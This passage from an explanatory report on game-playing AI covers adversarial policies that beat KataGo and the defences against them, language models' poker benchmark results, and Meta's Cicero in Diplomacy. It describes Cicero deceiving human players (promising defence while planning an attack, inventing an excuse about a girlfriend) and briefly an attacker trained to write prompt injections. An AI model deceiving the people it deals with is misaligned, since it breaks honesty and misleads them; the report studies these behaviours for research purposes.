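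Researchers have since looked for tests that need less computation and apply more broadly. Milec and colleagues point out that when the opponent's strategy is completely fixed, a program searching a few moves ahead can find its best reply in one backward pass, without running CFR. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates exploitability exactly, because a program can score well against fixed opponents by exploiting their flaws and still be easy to exploit itself. For games with more than two players, *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) presents a method that tries to reduce exploitability directly, though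 without a worst-case guarantee.

### The attacks on KataGo

Once a program's strategy is fixed, finding a best response becomes a single-player problem that a second program can learn to solve. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such a program against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned through self-play, and it searches before each move.

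Their program, the adversary, played against a copy of KataGo that no longer learned. It trained only on its own moves, because its goal was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary faced early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, then ones that searched more. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack didn't use the network's internal settings.

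The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. Another adversary, trained against the protected version, found a different weakness.

This second adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. It then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside and captures all of it. The positions look absurd because KataGo passes up many chances to save its stones. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo can still give itself a high chance of winning many moves after its position is lost.

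The table shows how the adversary did against the original KataGo. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean a longer search before each move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, and 10 million visits take more than an hour on powerful home computers. The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness, but it loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

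People can learn the trick too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Beating KataGo through ordinary strong play is much harder. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

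### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring trick had already begun. The original adversary soon stopped winning, even against versions that searched very little. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against a defended version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the trick.

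Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own defence, after more than a year of further training. For the second, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to resist each new attack. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network, which is designed to pick up local patterns. They wanted to know whether the usual type was why KataGo missed large rings.

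They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's own, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's own, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
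| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The ring attacks differ in details such as the ring's size and the shape of the stones inside it. People find them all about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one version often fails against another.

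The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. But the adversary had used less than 5% as much computing as the program it was attacking. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any known attack took little computing. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as the defence during the nine rounds.

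Since the vision transformer also failed, the researchers suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that only faces opponents that play as it does may never learn to judge these rings correctly.

Combining the usual network design with transformer layers may help somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) reduced the estimated chance of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24% this way. They measured this on 24 recorded games, so we can't infer from the results how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

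### What Go can and can't tell us about poker

KataGo lost because it misjudged positions that both players could see. Go hides no information, so the losses didn't come from bluffing at the wrong rate or revealing cards. The case shows that a program can be far better than any human and still have a large weakness that ordinary play doesn't uncover. Professionals had used KataGo for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

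KataGo's weakness does not show that poker programs have a similar one. In its full form, CFR also learns about positions that its current strategy avoids, while KataGo learns mainly from lines of play that its own network rates highly. In limit hold'em, Cepheus's tiny measured exploitability is direct evidence that it has no such weakness.

Stratego programs such as Ataraxos are harder to judge. They learn from sampled games, as KataGo does, and the game is too large for anyone to calculate their exploitability. Pim Niemeijer's 20 games against Ataraxos were too few to show whether it can be exploited.

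### When many people look for a weakness

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top players at StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat top players at Dota 2. Both are fast-moving video games that hide much of the map from each side. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people had learned to beat both programs with experience, and suggested that this may have been because the training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. Dota 2 has five players on each side, but teammates share the same goal, so in theory it is still a two-player zero-sum game.

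A high win rate can hide such weaknesses. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play OpenAI Five online. The program won more than 99% of over 7,000 games, but some teams still beat it.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of programs to try to find its weaknesses. The main programs learned to beat a wide range of opponents, including older versions of themselves. Other programs, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main programs or in the league as a whole. Like the KataGo adversary, an exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player. It was useful because the main programs then had to learn to beat it. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank in StarCraft II, but a rank based on ordinary games doesn't measure how exploitable a program is.

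Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population may make programs harder to exploit than ordinary self-play does, but would take more computing power. The nine rounds of KataGo training used a similar idea but added only one new adversary per round, which may have been too little variety.

*GPT-Red* (2026) provides some evidence from outside games for training against varied opponents. It describes an attacker trained to write prompt injections, text meant to make a language model follow the wrong instructions. The models defending against it trained alongside it and became more resistant than models trained against attackers that did not learn. Including many different defenders encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weaknesses instead of relying on a single attack that worked on all of them.

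### How much protection do programs have in practice?

An exact equilibrium strategy would rule out these losses in two-player poker, but the programs that lost heavily to local best response had approached equilibrium only in simplified versions of the game.

Search and overnight fixes like Libratus's can repair some of the gaps this leaves. But search can still fail when the evaluations it relies on are wrong. Giving KataGo more search reduced the adversary's win rate but did not remove the weakness.

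Attackers in a real match also have far fewer resources. Local best response needs to know how a program would play every hand it could hold. The ring adversary used many machines for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, and it could query KataGo's network at any time. A poker professional sees only the program's actions and some of its cards. Simple habits are easier to spot. In Liar's Poker, for example, language models' bids revealed their digits.

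Keeping a program secret gives only partial protection, because an attack developed on one program can work on another. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. People using the trick did much better and beat several Go programs whose networks they couldn't inspect.

All these attacks also rely on the target staying the same while the attacker learns. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while opponents are still searching for its weaknesses, so that a successful attack might stop working.

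## How well do general language models play poker?

General language models, such as those behind chatbots, learned about poker mainly from text, whereas the strongest poker programs learned by playing or solving the game. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) lists strategy books, forum discussions and solver output among the likely sources. The models can explain pot odds and balanced ranges fluently, but their results depend heavily on the opponent. Two large tests of heads-up no-limit hold'em published in 2026 produced different rankings. One matched the models against a near-equilibrium program, and the other matched them against each other.

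### Against a near-equilibrium program

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues tested 13 language models against GTO Wizard AI, which powers the training tool of the same name. GTO stands for "game theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. The program learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and it searches before it acts. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

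Each model played 5,000 hands, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The model read a text description of the hand so far and replied with an action and its reasons. It had no calculator, and nothing carried over from one hand to the next. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 used their extra-high reasoning setting. The table shows results and standard errors in big blinds (bb) per 100 hands, corrected for luck with AIVAT.

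| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | −16 ± 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 ± 9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60 ± 15.1 |
| *Always folds* | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 ± 9.1 |
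| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 ± 15.3 |
| *Always checks or calls* | −241.1 ± 26.2 |

Every model lost, and Grok 4 and GPT-4o did about as badly as a player who always folds. (That player checks when it faces no bet, which helps explain why it lost less than the usual 75.) But the best result improved from −136 to −16 in under three years.

GPT-5.3 lost to GTO Wizard AI by about as much as Slumbot had in 2022. The comparison is indirect, because GPT-5.3 and Slumbot never played each other and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since. GTO Wizard AI's margin over GPT-5.3 was still three times what a strong professional usually wins. GPT-5.3 was also slow and expensive, since its 5,000 hands took 446 hours of running time, more than five minutes per hand, and cost $1,041.

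### Against each other

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published the Game Arena results in September 2026, using models available in February. Each of the ten models played 20,000 hands against every other model, 900,000 in total, with duplicate deals to reduce the effect of luck. The table also shows how each model responded in the big blind when its opponent opened with a raise.

| Model | Result in bb per 100 (95% interval) | Folded | Reraised |
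|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +47 (40 to 54) | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +30 (22 to 38) | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27 (15 to 39) | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 (12 to 24) | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +13 (6 to 20) | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +6 (0 to 12) | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 (−18 to −2) | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15 (−19 to −11) | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19 (−27 to −10) | 23% | 31% |
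| GPT-5 mini | −95 (−103 to −87) | 21% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 had an unrounded score of +46.6 and was the only model with a winning record against every opponent. It won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each one.

The scores add up to zero because every chip one model wins comes from another. GPT-5 mini accounts for 68% of the losses. The other nine models averaged +10.5, but without GPT-5 mini their average would have been zero. A model in this table can therefore have a positive score mainly because it won chips from one very weak player.

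No simple measure of aggression explains how the models ranked. GPT-5.2 opened with a raise on 92% of its hands and won the most, while GPT-5 mini did so on 98% and lost the most. Gemini 3 Pro was too cautious, opening with a raise on only 53% of its hands and often giving up its big blind.

Skill at chess didn't carry over to poker either. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating on the same platform, while Claude Opus 4.5 made money at poker despite being among the weakest chess players.

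GPT-5.2 also came first among 17 models in Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), a December test with ten players at each table. It played many hands with steady aggression, while Gemini 3 Flash came third with a very different style, playing few hands cautiously. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.1 had finished seven places below GPT-5.

### Why the rankings differ

Only three models took part in both of the large heads-up tests. The table gives their results in bb per 100.

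| Model | Against GTO Wizard AI | In Game Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22 | +18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30 | −15 |
| Grok 4 | −60 | +27 |

Grok 4 had the worst result of the three against the solver and the best against other models. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 in Game Arena is within the margin of error, but its lead over Gemini 3 Pro is not. The tests differed in several ways besides the opponents:

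| | GTO Wizard benchmark | Game Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks at the start of each hand | 200 big blinds | 100 big blinds |
| Record of earlier hands | None | Every earlier hand in the current set of 100 |
| Opponent's cards from earlier hands | Not available | All revealed, even after a fold |
| Strategy instructions | None reported beyond choosing a legal action and explaining it | Play the equilibrium strategy unless the opponent has habits to exploit |

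Any of these differences could have affected the results. Deeper stacks make it more expensive to build a large pot with a weak hand. A record of past hands, with every card shown, gives a model the information it needs to exploit an opponent. Game Arena also used each company's default settings, while Provost and colleagues set Grok 4 to high reasoning. Neither team changed one condition at a time, so their results don't show how much each difference mattered.

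Grok 4's success seems to have depended heavily on its opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided pairing in the tournament, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so its high average came from winning a lot against a few of them. It reraised 57% of the opening raises it faced, including with many of its worst hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that this worked mainly by exploiting weaker opponents. Many of these reraises would probably lose money against a near-equilibrium program, which defends well against them.

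Large winnings against weak players are weak evidence of how a model would do against a strong one, as the best response to the limit hold'em program A60 showed. A model that does poorly against a solver may still make money against other opponents.

### Scores for newer models

Newer models have since replaced those in both tests. In April and May 2026, Li and colleagues tested two later models against GTO Wizard AI with an ordinary prompt. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 2.5), and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 (standard error 2.8). Neither result is clearly better than GPT-5.3's.

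The most recent ratings come from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), published in November, which compares 28 models at heads-up no-limit hold'em. These are the top five:

| Model | Elo (95% interval) | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 439 (418 to 458) | 21.7 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 (403 to 433) | 11.2 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | 412 (396 to 431) | 15.0 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 (367 to 392) | 26.2 cents |
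| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 377 (362 to 391) | 1.4 cents |

The top three models are close enough that their order is uncertain. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-6 Astra's expected score is about 54% against GPT-5.5 and about 59% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, though it costs roughly 16 times as much per turn as Gemini 3.7 Flash. These ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would lose to a solver, or by how much.

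### Misread cards and predictable play

Some of the errors are basic misreadings of the cards. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. It mostly made this mistake when it first received its cards, and the error then affected the rest of the hand. All the models they tested made such errors. In an example that Li and colleagues repeat from the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four with 5-4-3-4-3 on the board, which makes a full house, but its written reasoning described a king and a queen with no pair.

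Misread cards probably explain only part of the losses. Provost and colleagues also found that the models randomise too little. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its best hands and called with almost everything else, so an observant opponent could fold most hands to a reraise and lose very little.

GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to opponents, so it would not exploit a model's frequency errors, and those errors alone lose nothing against equilibrium play. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 big blinds per 100 hands could therefore be much smaller than what a well-informed opponent would win from it. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable, but they did not measure this.

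One cause may be that the models, judging by their written reasoning, usually look for the best action with the cards they hold, without considering the rest of their range as DeepStack and Pluribus do. Training data may also contribute. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) points out that human data mostly presents a single action for each situation instead of probabilities for different actions.

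A model's action can also contradict its own reasoning. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that a ten and a three were weak and that it should fold, then raised. In another case, GPT-4o judged a king and a ten weak and favored folding, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

Dai and colleagues measured these problems by having GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 reasoning samples from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. The table shows the average grades in limit hold'em for the smallest model and for o4-mini, the strongest overall.

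| What the grader looked for | Qwen2.5-3B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic reasoning instead of rules of thumb | 0.55 | 1.57 |
| Correct facts about the hand and the game | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| An action that matches the reasoning | 1.60 | 1.88 |

The small model's factual errors were a much bigger problem than its contradictory actions, and o4-mini did better on all three measures. The evidence for contradictions in today's strongest models is limited, because the samples were small and all five models are now old.

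### Expert rules

Li and colleagues argue that models already know a lot about poker but often apply the wrong principle to a decision. Their system, PokerSkill, gives a model expert guidance for the situation at hand:

1. An ordinary program reads the cards and the betting history. It sorts the hand into one of 23 classes and the betting into one of about 60 patterns.
2. It selects the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, including tables of how often to play each hand before the flop.
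3. It works out which actions are reasonable, and the language model chooses among them.

The third step uses a budget for betting and another for calling. For a hand of class h in context c, the remaining budget is

B(h, c) − Σ<sub>t</sub> w(a<sub>t</sub>),

where B is the starting budget and w(a<sub>t</sub>) is the weight of each earlier bet, which grows with the size of the bet relative to the pot. A player who has paired the highest card on the board can usually bet in two of the three rounds after the flop appears, or call in all three. A player with a middle pair should usually call in only one or two. The budget makes the model take the whole hand into account, not just the latest bet.

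The table shows results against GTO Wizard AI in mbb per hand, with standard errors.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a model | | −132 ± 19 |

For GPT-5.5, the combination did better than either the model or the rules alone, and both differences are more than twice their standard errors. Claude Opus 4.6 also did clearly better with the combination than with its ordinary prompt, but its lead over the rules alone could be luck. Claude Opus 4.7's results are too noisy to show an improvement. Only the GPT-5.5 result is good evidence that a model adds something to the rules. Even this comparison may favour the model, because the version without one took the first action on the list of reasonable choices, and a better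 way of choosing might have narrowed the gap.

PokerSkill also reads the cards for the model, supplies frequencies it may lack and blocks unreasonable actions, so the improvement doesn't prove that models fail mainly by applying the wrong principle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the contributions of the expert rules and the model's judgement.

The PokerSkill paper describes the system as expert-level, but it was not tested against people. GPT-5.5 lost 57 mbb per hand (5.7 bb per 100), slightly more than a strong professional usually wins. PokerSkill doesn't use a solver during play, but the experts who wrote its advice had learned from solvers.

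### Solvers and further training

A language model can also use a solver to choose its actions. Dai and colleagues built such a system, ToolPoker, by training Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate about 5,000 examples of expert reasoning, with calls to the solver added. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the solver's action and calling the solver correctly.

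The table shows the average number of chips won over 100 hands against each of four poker programs.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −73 | −122 |
| Trained without tools | −41 | −78 |
| ToolPoker | +7 | +45 |

Training without tools made the model's explanations sound more expert, but the model still got many facts wrong. With the solver, it almost broke even against CFR-based programs, losing 3 chips in Leduc and 5 in limit hold'em. Dai and colleagues attribute these losses to occasional failed calls to the solver.

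The matches were too short to support that explanation. The Cepheus calculation used a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand for limit hold'em. With the same standard deviation, luck would typically shift a 100-hand result here by about 100 chips, though the players swapped seats, which should reduce this somewhat. ToolPoker probably did improve on the original model, but its small losses to the solvers and its modest wins could easily be luck. Its strength also comes mostly from the solver, so the results are weak evidence of the language model's own ability.

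Other researchers have used solvers to improve the model's reasoning rather than to choose its actions. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* converts a solver's output into a readable decision tree, which shows how the action should depend on the hand and the rest of the range. This cut the distance between the models' action probabilities and the solver's from 0.211 to 0.100. If the distance is the sum of the differences across actions, a model that bets 80% of the time and checks 20% would be 0.2 away from a solver that bets 70% and checks 30%.

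In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional Spin & Go player. Spin & Go is a fast three-player tournament in which players start with 25 big blinds. Training took ten hours on one graphics processor.

When this model played Slumbot with stacks of 200 big blinds, it lost heavily at first because it went all-in far too often. Going all-in can be right with 25 big blinds but is disastrous with 200. After Maugin and Cazenave added a rule that replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones, it won 13.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 30,000 hands, with a 95% margin of error of 12.9. This result is barely distinguishable from breaking even, and it depends on a rule the model did not learn.

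They then trained the model further on 270,000 hands generated by a solver. The new version beat the old one by 13.2 bb per 100 hands (margin of error 7.2) in a 10,000-hand match with short stacks. The new version did not play Slumbot. This training treated only the solver's most profitable action in each situation as correct, so it did not directly teach the model to randomise.

*PokerBench*, a set of poker problems with solver answers, also showed that further training improves play. But a match between GPT-4 and a model trained this way showed that learning only by imitating correct answers has limits.

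A model can write a program to play poker instead of making each decision itself. The program can calculate odds exactly and randomise at any rate its code specifies. In Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, models had five stages to write and improve a program, which then entered a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first. The better programs tended to be balanced or aggressive, while the weaker ones were more defensive. Because the programs only played each other, the results don't show how they would do against a strong solver.

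### Do the models adapt to their opponents?

Language models can read a long record of past hands without special training, so they seem well suited to opponent modelling. Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) tested this in *Poker Arena* by giving each of seven models a notebook it could update after each hand and use in later ones. The main experiment consisted of 50 seven-player tournaments of 20 hands each. Every player started each tournament with $1,000 in chips and an empty notebook.

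Claude Opus 4.6 finished $15,730 ahead and came first in 14 tournaments. As in Game Arena, much of the winnings came from one weak player. Kimi K2 lost $12,558, about 65% of total losses.

Singla and colleagues also scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine skills. The opponent-reading score combined how differently a model played against different opponents with how specific its written observations were. Grok 4 scored highest, at only 0.46. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips but ranked fifth on the average of all nine skills, so the scores are a doubtful predictor of winnings.

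A separate experiment tested whether notes from an earlier tournament helped. Three models each played ten pairs of tournaments, with the notes in one tournament of each pair and without them in the other.

| Model | Average change with earlier notes, in chips per tournament | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +115 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −43 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | −109 | 0.10 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that memory helps some models and hurts others, but none of these differences is statistically significant. An experiment would need nearly 30 pairs of tournaments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 115 chips to GPT-5.4. The models knew their opponents only by aliases that stayed the same within a tournament, so notes about a particular player might have been useless or misleading in the next one.

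Models had a better chance to adapt in Game Arena, where they could see up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent, with every card revealed. But unlike AlphaExploitem's developers, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not report how the models played without this history, so Grok 4's large wins could have come from learning its opponents' habits or from an aggressive style that happened to work well against them.

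## What happens when the players can talk?

A poker player can mislead an opponent only through betting. In some other games of hidden information, players can also make promises, form alliances, accuse each other and lie.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can support another player's unit, so two allies can achieve what neither could alone. But no agreement is binding, and according to Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY* page, players can misrepresent their plans. The players' shares of the final score always add up to 100%, but any two can gain together at the expense of the other five.

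### Why talk is harder to believe than a bet

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and don't commit the sender to anything. A bet is easier to believe because the bettor can lose money. In the earlier 100-chip example, a bet raises the opponent's estimate that the bettor has the best hand from 25% to two thirds. If the player could instead announce "I have the best hand", players with weak hands would all say it too, because it would cost them nothing, and the estimate would stay at 25%.

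In a two-player zero-sum game, the listener loses whatever the sender gains from a message, so the listener can safely ignore the message. Talk becomes useful in general-sum games, where players can gain or lose together, and in games with several players, where allies can share a gain. If two allies can capture a territory only by attacking it in the same turn, neither has a reason to lie about which territory to attack.

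Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measure the temptation to break a promise as

Γ<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>a</sub> u<sub>i</sub>(a, p<sub>−i</sub>) − u<sub>i</sub>(p),

where p is the set of actions that all the players have promised, p<sub>−i</sub> is the set promised by everyone except player i, and u<sub>i</sub> is player i's payoff. Suppose three players have five tokens each. Any tokens they put into a shared pot double in number, and the players divide them equally. If all three promise to contribute everything and do so, each ends up with 10. A player who secretly keeps all five tokens ends up with about 11.7, so the temptation is 1.7. The group's total falls from 30 to 25. If the temptation is zero, the other players have more reason to believe the promise.

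### Why self-play is not enough

In November 2022, Meta presented Cicero, the first program to play Diplomacy at a human level while negotiating in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains why self-play alone, which had been enough to train programs for chess and poker, was not enough to train Cicero.

Copies of a program that train together can settle on conventions that nobody else shares, like the players in the lemonade game who each aimed for a different equilibrium. An earlier self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, even without messages, because it didn't follow the norms that human allies expected. Language makes it harder to match human conventions, since the meanings of words are conventions too. In earlier experiments, programs that learned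 to communicate through self-play did their tasks well but used language that people could not understand.

Pluribus, the six-player poker program, succeeded without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest this may be because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

### Planning anchored to human play

Cicero combines a language model that writes messages with a planner that chooses moves. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) describes four steps:

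1. Cicero predicts what every player will do, based on the board and its conversations.
2. It refines these predictions and chooses an "intent", which is a set of planned moves for itself and the player it is writing to.
3. The language model writes several possible messages that fit the intent.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, inconsistent with the intent or strategically harmful.

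Cicero recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays its latest planned move at the end of the turn.

For the first step, Cicero uses a network trained to imitate people. A program that only imitates people is easy to exploit. A player could falsely write, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In human games, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so the program might leave Paris even if that were a terrible move.

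The planning method, piKL, therefore assumes that each player wants to do well but also tends to act as people usually do. Player i's strategy π<sub>i</sub> maximises

u<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) − λ KL(π<sub>i</sub>, τ<sub>i</sub>),

where τ<sub>i</sub> is the imitation network's prediction, called the anchor, and λ is the strength of the pull towards it. KL is the same measure of difference as in Ataraxos's training, but here the penalty keeps the predictions close to human behaviour.

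At each step of the calculation, the probability of an action a is proportional to τ<sub>i</sub>(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's estimated value. Suppose England has promised to retreat, the anchor gives a 20% chance that it will attack instead, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to England than retreating. The predicted chance of an attack is 22% if λ is 1, 40% if λ is 0.1 and 97% if λ is 0.02. Cicero predicts whether a player will keep a promise from what people usually do after such a conversation and what the player would gain by breaking it, without separately classifying the message as a lie.

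In a test position, Cicero played France and offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat and withdrew its own fleet. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust Cicero, Cicero predicted a 90% chance that England would attack and kept its armies on the coast.

Cicero uses a much weaker pull, with λ = 0.003, to choose its own move. If the anchor gives a promised move a 99% chance and a betrayal 1%, Cicero will choose the betrayal when it is worth only about 0.014 more. Cicero's conversations therefore influence its predictions of other players more than they restrict its own moves.

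### Matching messages to moves

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters. After training on internet text, it learned from 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages. Teaching it how words relate to moves required labeling each message with an intent. The moves a player eventually made were an unreliable guide to that intent, because players lie or change their minds.

Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a separate model to predict moves from conversations, using only situations where an automatic check judged that the player was not lying. They then used this model to label all the messages. In a small test, the labels matched the messages' content 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. During a game, the language model received the move that Cicero planned to make that turn, which helped keep its messages honest but risked revealing an attack to the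 victim.

The filters dealt with some of the remaining problems. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in one test. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the intent, but it rejected 24% of all messages. A third filter blocked messages that would reduce Cicero's expected score, so Cicero could keep quiet about an attack without lying about it.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The players did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Negotiation lasted only five minutes per turn, which may have made its mistakes harder to notice.

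### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledge that some of its messages contradicted its plans. Meta attributes part of Cicero's strength to its "use of honesty", and The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* calls it almost entirely honest. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, went further and said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

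Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disagree. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than telling the truth, which does not require a program to have beliefs or intentions. They found several examples in Cicero's games:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
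- Also as France, it agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, then proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been. It replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The first example is the most serious because Cicero had already planned the attack when it made the promise, so a later change of plan can't explain it. Cicero's design may explain this. Only its messages about the current turn depended on its own planned move. Its messages about later turns used moves predicted by a model that imitates people, and people often lie in Diplomacy. The filter for contradictory messages also missed about a third of them.

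These examples disprove the claim that Cicero never deliberately betrayed allies, at least by Park and colleagues' definition, but they don't show how often it did. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) provide some figures in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The players recorded their planned moves before negotiating, and a program compared plans, messages and final orders.

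| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

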